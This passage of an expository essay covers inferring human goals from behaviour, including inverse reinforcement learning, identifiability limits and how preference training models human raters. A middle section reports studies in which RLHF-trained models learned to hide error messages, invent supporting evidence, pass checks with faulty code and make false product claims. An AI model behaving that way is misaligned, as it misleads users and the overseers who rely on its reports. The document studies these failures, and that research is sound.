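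The experiments are more informative about the size of the error. In three grid worlds, the simulated person underestimated how often her moves would go astray, or was too short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, she misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to play. In each case, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The experiments also used recordings of ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed planner came closer to a policy fitted to these players.

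These tests were fairly easy, though. The learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and already knew everything else about the reward, so offsetting rewards like those in the bar example could not arise. The assumed planner also improved by mixing in more of the players' own policy, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may leave out another that used to cancel it.

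Skalse and Abate object that the proof measures the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be small even when their rankings are opposite. They add that it assumes a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their results are a reasonable guide when a designer knows the form of the goal and needs one missing parameter, such as a driver's destination. They are a much less reliable guide for someone who hopes to learn human values from scratch.

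### What a biased person can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to learn than a perfectly rational person's. A perfect chooser takes the train every morning whether it is better by 1 or by 3, so her record can't show how much she prefers it. A noisy chooser with β at 1 takes it on 73% of mornings if it is better by 1 and on 95% if it is better by 3.

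Systematic biases can also make preferences easier to infer. In one driving example, a driver who plans well ahead behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can tell which she prefers.

Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions each. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, and always gave the learner a correct model of how each person planned. With 30 observed steps, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the learner did better than with a rational person. Optimists were the most informative, followed by people who treated likely and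 unlikely outcomes as almost equally probable. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

The benefit also depends on modelling the bias correctly. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In the café example, if the walker did want coffee, the prior gave that a probability of 50%, while the modeller who assumed she knew the café was shut gave it 14%.

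Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount could still do better than one that assumed only noise. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that the slightest error about discounting or transitions can ruin the inference. Chan's learner had only 64 reward functions to choose from, so it was unlikely to encounter a pair like the plain function and the hangover function.

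They simulated people because they saw no way to score the method on real ones. Scoring it on real people would require knowing each person's true reward function. A researcher could ask people what they want, but she would then have to make assumptions about the biases in their answers.

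## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A modeller who avoids all these errors may still be unable to work out what someone wants. Many different reward functions will fit the same behaviour even if she knows exactly how the person plans, and every reward function will fit it if she knows nothing about how the person plans.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The woman who could stop at a bar after work is an example of the milder problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, she behaved the same way whether the bar gave her 1, or gave her 91 followed by a hangover of −100. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described the general pattern. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then, in the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, add

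F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. The best policy stays the same. For the hangover, the potential is 100 at the bar and zero everywhere else, so walking in adds 0.9 × 100 = 90 and leaving subtracts 100.

The additions cancel over time. Discounted back to the start, the first two are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so Φ(s₁) cancels, as does the potential of each later state. In the long run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where she started and not on what she does. Watching a noisy chooser doesn't reveal the potential either, because the potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann rule uses only the differences between those values.

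Ng and his colleagues also proved that, unless the modeller assumes more about the environment, any change to the rewards other than adding a potential or multiplying them all by a positive number can alter the best policy. Adding a potential does little harm, because the best policy stays the same in any environment as long as the person's discount factor does not change.

The problem is worse when two reward functions imply the same behaviour only under present conditions, as they did for the walker on the slippery grid. Suppose a commuter can cycle, which is worth −3 to her, or take a bus that is late half the time. She may dislike buses, so that every trip is worth −5, or she may hate being late, so that a punctual trip is worth 0 and a late one −10. The bus is worth −5 on average in both cases, so with β at 1 she cycles 88% of the time. If the buses start running on time, she will still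 take one only 12% of the time if she dislikes buses, but 95% of the time if she hates being late.

A punctual trip could in fact be worth any number X, as long as a late one is worth −10 − X, so the old record puts no limit on what the punctual bus is worth to her. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if the data can't distinguish reward functions with the same average, the learnt reward can take any value for an action whose consequences have changed.

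### Questions that don't need the reward function

Some "what if" questions have the same answer under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which ones, for people and firms that look ahead when choosing among a few options in each period. It assumes that the modeller knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random noise.

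With A options and X states, such a model has A × X payoffs. Behaviour gives only (A − 1) × X independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. So the modeller can set X of the payoffs to any values and still fit the data perfectly. A question has a definite answer only if the answer doesn't depend on these arbitrary values.

Removing an option passes this test, as long as the remaining options lead where they did before. Adding an amount that the modeller can specify in advance, such as a grant of £500, also passes. Percentage changes generally fail, as do most changes in the transitions. A new option passes only if its payoffs and consequences are mixtures of those of the existing options. This fits the ferry example, where the prediction depended on whether the walker cared about time or the view.

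With two options, for example, behaviour reveals the difference in long-run value between always choosing one and always choosing the other. The modeller can calculate how much a fixed grant would change this difference, but not how much a 10% discount would, because that depends on the original price, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that pays 9 to enter a market and 5.5 per period to stay in it, and receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers seldom have data on such costs, so they usually set one of them to zero. The table shows how likely the firm is to enter when demand is low.

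| | True costs | Equipment value set to 0 | Cost of staying set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost of entry | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Entry without a subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry with 0.9 off the cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry with 10% off the cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three models fit the firm's behaviour exactly. But if the firm's equipment is worth nothing when it leaves, it needs another reason to enter, so the model in the middle column infers that the firm receives 0.5 for entering. The model then predicts that a small tax of 10% on that payment would reduce entry.

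The same thing happened with data on American farmland. An earlier model by Scott set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices to estimate these costs instead, and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a tax on fertiliser.

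Stronger assumptions about payoffs can let a modeller answer more questions. For example, if the modeller assumes that profits depend on demand in a known way, they can work out the effect of more volatile demand, though the answer depends on that assumption being right. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study what a modeller can still learn when the data are consistent with more than one answer in a follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

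Welfare is harder to identify than behaviour. A modeller may be able to predict how people will respond to a change without knowing how much better or worse off it makes them. For fixed grants, at least, the data determine both the response and the change in welfare.

The economists' results also depend on knowing the planner, which includes the discount factor. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that a modeller can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs using choices alone without restricting what people might want. That is why Alice's delay could look like indifference to her task.

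### Salad, cake and three planners

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a modeller who knows nothing about a person's planner but is given everything else, including what the person would do in every possible state. Suppose the person always picks salad over cake. She may prefer salad and plan perfectly. She may prefer cake and be perfectly anti-rational, always picking what she likes least. Or she may have no goals at all, and her planner produces the same choices whatever the reward function.

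Changing the menu doesn't show which account is right, because all three make identical predictions in every situation. If the salad runs out and the woman takes toast over cake, the rational account is that she likes toast better than cake, and the anti-rational account is that she likes it less. On the account without goals, her planner picks toast when there is no salad.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, which proves the theorem. This is why more observation doesn't help the way it did with the bus. Watching someone in enough different environments will settle everything that matters about her reward function if the modeller knows she plans perfectly, but no set of environments is enough if the modeller doesn't know her planner.

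A system that acts on a guess could therefore do very badly. Its regret under a given reward function is how far its policy falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, for any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The person's behaviour does not rule out that reward function.

In an informal account of the theorem, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a different button. The outsider may have performed something like forced brain surgery on the agent, freed it from a tiresome social duty, or changed which button gives it pleasure. Even an observer who has the agent's complete program can't tell which of these happened.

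### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simpler theories, which scientists usually use to reject absurd ones, gives little reason to reject the anti-rational cake-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the cake-lover is barely more complicated than the salad-lover, because a programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner.

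The account in which the woman has no goals may well be the simplest of the three. Any correct account has to generate her whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. The account without goals adds only an instruction to ignore the reward function. Another short account gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she would have done anyway, and a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

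A sensible account of a person's goals has to be longer than a description of her policy because it also has to identify her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy already includes what she would pay for chocolate, but a sensible account must also include how much of that price came from the digits and how much from liking chocolate.

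Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, because nobody can define a "sensible" account precisely enough for a proof. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the right answer is a single character. But in any ordinary language, adding two minus signs barely lengthens an account, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

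### Harmless for prediction, serious for help

A caterer, or anyone else who only has to predict the woman's choices or plan around them, can use any of the three accounts. Which one is true matters much more to a friend who wants to bring her something nice. If she loves salad, she would like more of it. If she loves cake, she has been missing out on it for years. On the third account, she doesn't want anything.

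When several accounts fit the recorded behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless only if they also agree in every other situation. The accounts of the colleague's driving agreed only until she moved to a new city.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the easy goal inference problem, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the general problem wide open, even under these assumptions.

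A perfect model of someone's behaviour only lets an AI imitate her. To do better than she does, the AI has to depart from her behaviour somewhere, and its model of her mistakes determines where. The colleague drives on 77% of mornings although the train is faster. An assistant that copies her will book the train on the other 23%. If it treats the driving as a bad habit, it will book the train every day, and if it treats the driving as a preference, it will never do so. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as the most important part of the system.

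Ordinary machine learning can't supply a model of human error, because it improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, and accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Christiano thought that simple models of error were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that a list of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

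Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, so an IRL algorithm would accept that theory no matter how much data it had. But an assistant that offered Bob cigarettes at random moments would probably not be helping him.

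Steinhardt and Evans don't think that withholding the cigarettes imposes someone else's values on Bob. They argue that people judge such cases by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Such judgments can also be wrong, since another smoker with exactly the same record as Bob might enjoy every cigarette and defend the habit on reflection.

One of Christiano's readers suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI could fall back on protecting their ability to act for themselves. But to apply this to Bob, the AI would have to know whether he chooses cigarettes or whether they limit his choices.

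### Learning the mistakes as well

A machine might learn people's mistakes along with their goals. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, tried this, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions behind it. The first is that the person's planner is close to noisily rational. The learner starts with a flexible planner that behaves this way, then adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The second is that the learner can study the planner under supervision, using examples that come with the answers.

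Starting from noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational cake-lover, because her planner is about as far from noisily rational as possible. It is less useful for the colleague, since both a habit of driving and a mild liking for it are compatible with a fairly rational planner. Supervision could help more. A researcher could pay her for every minute she saves in a driving game, and would then know roughly what she is trying to do when she falls short. But applying the results to her commute means assuming that she makes the same mistakes there, when nobody is paying her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work a promising first try.

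A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed looking for trades that cancel out. Suppose someone swaps tokens A and E for B, then B for C, then C for A. She has A again but has lost an E for nothing. If she then trades the A for ten Es, she evidently values Es, so she may have been ignoring small losses. The reader pointed out that this conclusion assumes she doesn't value trading itself. If she enjoys haggling, she may not have made a mistake.

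### How many assumptions are enough?

Each of these methods needs a premise about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply this premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Another reader thought that obvious examples would rule out many wrong theories of what a person wants. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this was enough to reject any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. It is enough only if one already assumes that he wasn't anti-rational. Armstrong replied that such examples do eliminate many reward functions, but that many of those remaining are simpler than the right one, and that eliminating them all would amount to writing out the right reward function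 by hand.

The reader objected that the failure of one assumption, simplicity, is weak evidence against all the others. The objection is fair, because the theorem doesn't show that a workable set of assumptions is impossible to find. Armstrong said he wanted to make IRL work, not discard it. He and the reader still disagreed about whether a few simple constraints could make the result safe, and neither offered a tested set.

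Even a plausible assumption about people can mislead an AI about their goals. Another participant in the discussion suggested assuming that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. The reply was that human actions may be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. In that case, an AI that relied on the assumption would conclude that people want that future.

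### How people interpret one another

The same theorem applies when people judge each other, yet they often agree. *Humans interpreting humans* gives examples that most people accept, including about themselves, such as that somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, or that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. The essay attributes this agreement to people using much the same mental machinery to judge themselves and others. It therefore proposes the normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about that person's actual preferences and mistakes.

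This would settle the salad case and probably Bob's, since hardly anyone would describe a diner as perfectly anti-rational, and most people recognise addiction. The essay adds that modellers already rely on such judgements, without saying so, when they choose scenarios and adjust a model until the agent looks human. This is fine, according to the essay, as long as they don't mistake it for neutral tuning.

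But people agree less than these examples suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. One of the essay's readers noted that an angry outburst could be a friend's passing tantrum, a joke or a threat to kill, and that a non-human observer might not know which. Shared judgements can also be wrong. If most people mistook a medical symptom for laziness, an AI that learned from them would make the same mistake.

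### Choices made after reflection

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices come closer to their true values when they think for longer, ask experts or try each option for a while before deciding. An AI could then learn people's values by predicting what they would choose under such conditions, which makes the problem one of prediction again. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm remains difficult.

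The assumption is attractive because it matches how people treat their own decisions. If Bob spent three months without cigarettes and then decided against smoking, most people would take that decision more seriously than his next trip to the shop to buy some. But someone has to specify what counts as good reflection, and the outcome may depend on how they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds. Their final choice would be the same whether they had seen a mistake or simply given in to a good argument.

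### Inferring values from other values

Behaviour also gives no direct evidence of how a person values outcomes they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never had a chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He is still confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. Statistics about other people may be enough to predict which songs someone will like, but not how they would feel about a catastrophe that has never happened.

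His proposal is to represent why people value things. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that the person expects o to make to something else she cares about. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 10% to 4% (the numbers are invented). Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. A standard IRL algorithm might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would wrongly expect her to want the vaccine even after she learned that it didn't work.

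This helps with cases like the late bus, where the modeller needs to know whether someone cares about an action or its consequences. But it assumes that people pursue their values sensibly, so it doesn't help when the planner is unknown. If Miriam wanted flu but was anti-rational, she would also get the vaccine.

De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. He imagines someone who values smoking only because they believe it does almost no harm. His method could predict that this person would stop wanting to smoke if they knew the truth, but it doesn't determine whether an AI should help them smoke in the meantime.

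## The model of the human rater in preference training

These ideas are most widely used in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, raters compare pairs of answers and a developer infers from their choices what makes an answer good. The behaviour is just a choice between two options, but the developer still needs a planner for the rater.

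### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual planner is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a score r and sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, which gives A a probability of exp(β × r(A)) / (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) and setting β to 1 gives the formula above. Developers can set β to 1 because nothing else fixes the units of the score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the two names as referring to the same model.

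*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes three stages of training. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to score answers so that the raters' choices are as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit scores A about 1 higher than B, the same gap as for the colleague who took the train on 73 mornings out of 100.

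In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned version. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the ideal result, which is the same as the one for the colleague with a habit of driving. The fine-tuned model replaces the habit, the score replaces the value, and β becomes 1/c, where c is the weight of the penalty. If the fine-tuned model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one answer scores 1 point higher, and c is 0.5, the probability of the higher-scoring answer rises from 50% to 88%. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

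The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are really single numbers. But the last stage of training pushes the language model towards whatever answers score highest, including those for which the approximation is poor.

### An answer that hides its failure

As an invented example, suppose answer A is worth 2 to the rater and answer B is worth 1. The rater can't see B's failure, so B looks worth 3 and she prefers it 73% of the time. The reward model then scores B 1 point higher than A, when it should score it 1 point lower. With c at 0.5, the trained model gives B 88% of the time, compared with 12% if the scores were correct. Hiring more raters would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

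Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Their simulated rater sees only a log. She forms beliefs about what might have happened, averages the values of the possibilities, and applies the Boltzmann rule to the averages. If the log contains no error, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the message. When the rater isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors.

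Too much suspicion causes a different failure. If a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, a sceptical rater may assume that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to print a long report that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and accepting a worse result to look good "overjustification". They proved that whenever training favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

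Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 people three minutes each to check answers about long passages, and 10 students ten minutes each to check computer programs. After RLHF, the students approved 14 percentage points more of the programs, although the programs were hardly more often correct. For the questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment. Nobody had designed the training to mislead, but the models had learnt to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the checkers' own tests. The models were small, the checkers had little time, and an automatic score replaced the raters during training.

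A developer who knows what raters believe can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues accounted for the rater's beliefs when inferring values in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected version found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that if the comparisons fully determine the values, a small error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This result is more reassuring than those on discounting, where the slightest error could reverse the ranking.

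Often, though, the comparisons don't determine the values. If the developer knows that the rater believed B was a success, she can infer that a real success would be worth 1 more than A. But she can't infer how bad a hidden failure is, because the rater didn't know that B was one. To learn that, the developer would have to show raters some failures that aren't hidden.

Writing down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is also unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore revises the model to use beliefs about a few features. In an early RLHF experiment, for example, raters approved of a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If the developer knows that the raters thought the hand was grasping the ball, she can attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré prove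 that this method identifies a rater's values when the rater's beliefs vary enough between examples to separate the features. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but the work is purely theoretical.

Another approach is to change what the rater knows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing both the shopper and the rater. When the rater judged the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero, so the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had 8K resolution. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, both satisfaction and benefit rose. This method also did better in a study with human users. The developer doesn't have to model the rater's beliefs,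 but does need a simulation that brings out the failures that matter.

A wrong model of the rater can do harm even when the rater is truthful. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model that at first accurately predicted the results of a simulated push. Bradley–Terry training with a truthful simulated judge then moved 27 to 43 percentage points of probability onto impossible outcomes. A method that was given the judge's rule used the same comparisons without this error. The main results come from one language model and one kind of judge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots.

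### Raters who want different things

The standard reward model also treats all the raters as one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users value a mention of the grant at −1 and the other 20% value it at 20 (the values are invented). The average value is 3.2, but if each user always picks the answer she prefers, answers that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons with answers that don't, and the reward model scores them about 1.4 lower.

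When raters differ in ways the model can't see, the learnt scores provably rank answers by how often each one beats the others on average, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. A rater's vote doesn't show how much she cares about the result. The scores still rank answers by average value if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer, but in general no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

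One rater can also follow different instructions on different days. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness-only model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

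They addressed this by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range is wide where the hidden differences matter. When they judged answers by the bottom of this range, the better of two versions preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. When they used the same version's average scores, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so the improvement came from caution rather than a better estimate of what raters wanted. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

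Later work has built on the Borda result and found further difficulties. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't reveal what types of rater there are. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Asking people to rank all three answers at once would tell the two cases apart, because half the raters put B last in the second case and none do in the first.

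According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that as the pool of raters grows, majority preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. The same paper describes a method by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweights the Bradley–Terry fit and avoids some of the Borda count's faults.

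Other researchers keep the formula but fit it to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of her comparisons. This method would help the student who needs the grant, but it still assumes that she sees what she is judging. Some models use a separate β for each rater, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that one person may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others.

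Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings that spanned the whole scale. People may have no real opinion about a routine greeting, but a reward model will still score it. Researchers could measure this by asking the same people twice, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers did not even report how far their raters agreed.

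### A training rule from prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues brought more psychology into the model of the rater by using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In their account, people compare each outcome with a reference point, care less about each further step away from it, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

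Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and let z₀ be a reference point that measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training then maximises

λ_good × σ(b × (r − z₀)) for a good answer, and λ_bad × σ(b × (z₀ − r)) for a bad one

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), b sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set how much good and bad answers count. The curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides.

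A model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO from the same starting model and data. In judgements of general answer quality, KTO on its own clearly beat DPO at two sizes of the Llama model, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia, another family of models.

This is weak evidence that prospect theory describes raters. By default, both λs are 1, so the method doesn't include loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good answers between one and one and a half times the total weight of bad ones, whereas loss aversion would give bad ones more. The shape of the curve did matter, since replacing it with a straight line reduced the mathematics score to 42.0%. But they also offer a non-psychological explanation, which is that a flattening curve makes training largely ignore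 the examples that fit the model worst, many of which may be mislabelled. They also think a curve for gambles with money is almost certainly wrong for text.

KTO also doesn't correct for the rater's mistakes. Lang's and Siththaranjan's methods are designed to infer what led to a rater's choice, whereas KTO takes each label as given and uses the curve to set how strongly it affects training. If answer B hides its failure and the rater labels it good, KTO will make B more likely too.

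In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on KTO, added a part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They proved that a common technique for stabilising training has a similar effect. Training on fresh answers from the current model usually works better than training on a fixed set, and in their tests it produced 1.3 to 1.6 times as many wins against a strong model. Their adjusted method closed this gap using the fixed set, provided that the data were good enough. They assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of winning money.

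The adjusted method also worked for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Other researchers have used KTO in the same way. *Step-KTO* (2025) takes its labels for final answers from an automatic check, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) takes labels from running code. In these uses the curve is just a training technique, because there is no human rater for it to describe.

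### When the rater is not a person

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. But *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and automatic checks alongside human raters as sources of preference labels. One method, Constitutional AI, has a model improve its own answers using principles people have written. The list doesn't give proportions, so we can't tell from it how much any particular laboratory still relies on human comparisons.

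The choice of rater affects which mistakes a developer has to model. Written principles can reduce disagreement by giving every rater the same standard, but they don't help a rater, human or AI, notice an error message that the assistant has suppressed. An automatic check can catch this failure if it tests for the right thing. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the training reward came from an automatic check that ran the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learnt to pass simple tests with programs that were wrong.

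## Agent models tested against purely statistical ones

An agent model needs assumptions about goals and planning that a statistical model doesn't. These assumptions may not improve predictions in familiar conditions. In Kim and colleagues' street and highway games, a model that copied people's actions predicted single moves better than the agent model. But if people's goals are stable, the agent model should predict better when circumstances change. Researchers have tested this idea with a new railway, a school subsidy, simulated traffic and a large collection of gambles.

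### What makes a test fair

In a fair test, the researcher fits both models to data from one set of conditions and scores them on data from another. Holding back some of the original data for scoring isn't enough, because those cases come from the same conditions. A model that has learnt only that a walker takes the bridge 95% of the time will predict the held-back cases well but fail once the bridge closes.

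Both models also need the same information. If only the agent model has travel times, the test may show only that travel times are useful. The researcher should finalise both models before looking at the new behaviour, since an agent model with enough adjustable parts can be made to fit almost anything afterwards.

The choice of score also matters. In one Mexican experiment, about 97% of children aged 6 to 11 went to school without a subsidy and nearly 99% did with one. A model that ignored the subsidy would have been wrong about attendance with the subsidy by only about two percentage points. To test whether a model captures how people respond to a change, researchers have to compare the predicted and actual changes as well as the final levels.

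### A railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, planners usually forecast city traffic with gravity models. These make the flow of travellers between two zones proportional to the sizes of the zones and inversely proportional to the travel time between them, much like the formula for gravity between two masses. The economist Daniel McFadden thought planners could learn little from such models about a new kind of transport. He decided to forecast the use of BART, an electric railway that San Francisco was then building.

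McFadden recounts in Access Magazine (2002) that his team collected data on individual commuters and their trips, surveying them in 1972 and 1973 and interviewing the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. Their model calculated the probability of each person's choice from details such as the number of blocks to the bus stop and the time spent waiting. It used multinomial logit, which is the same formula as the Boltzmann rule, but McFadden interpreted the randomness as a spread of tastes across the population.

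| Way of getting to work | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The official forecast had been that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. BART also overestimated its total ridership. According to another piece in Access Magazine, it expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

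However, the official forecast was a weak benchmark. McFadden describes it as only loosely related to gravity-model calculations, with some boosterism added, and *BART's First Five Years* (1979) attributes the disappointing ridership partly to optimistic predictions. A careful statistician might have done much better, so although the result shows that an agent model can forecast demand for something new, it's poor evidence that a statistical model can't.

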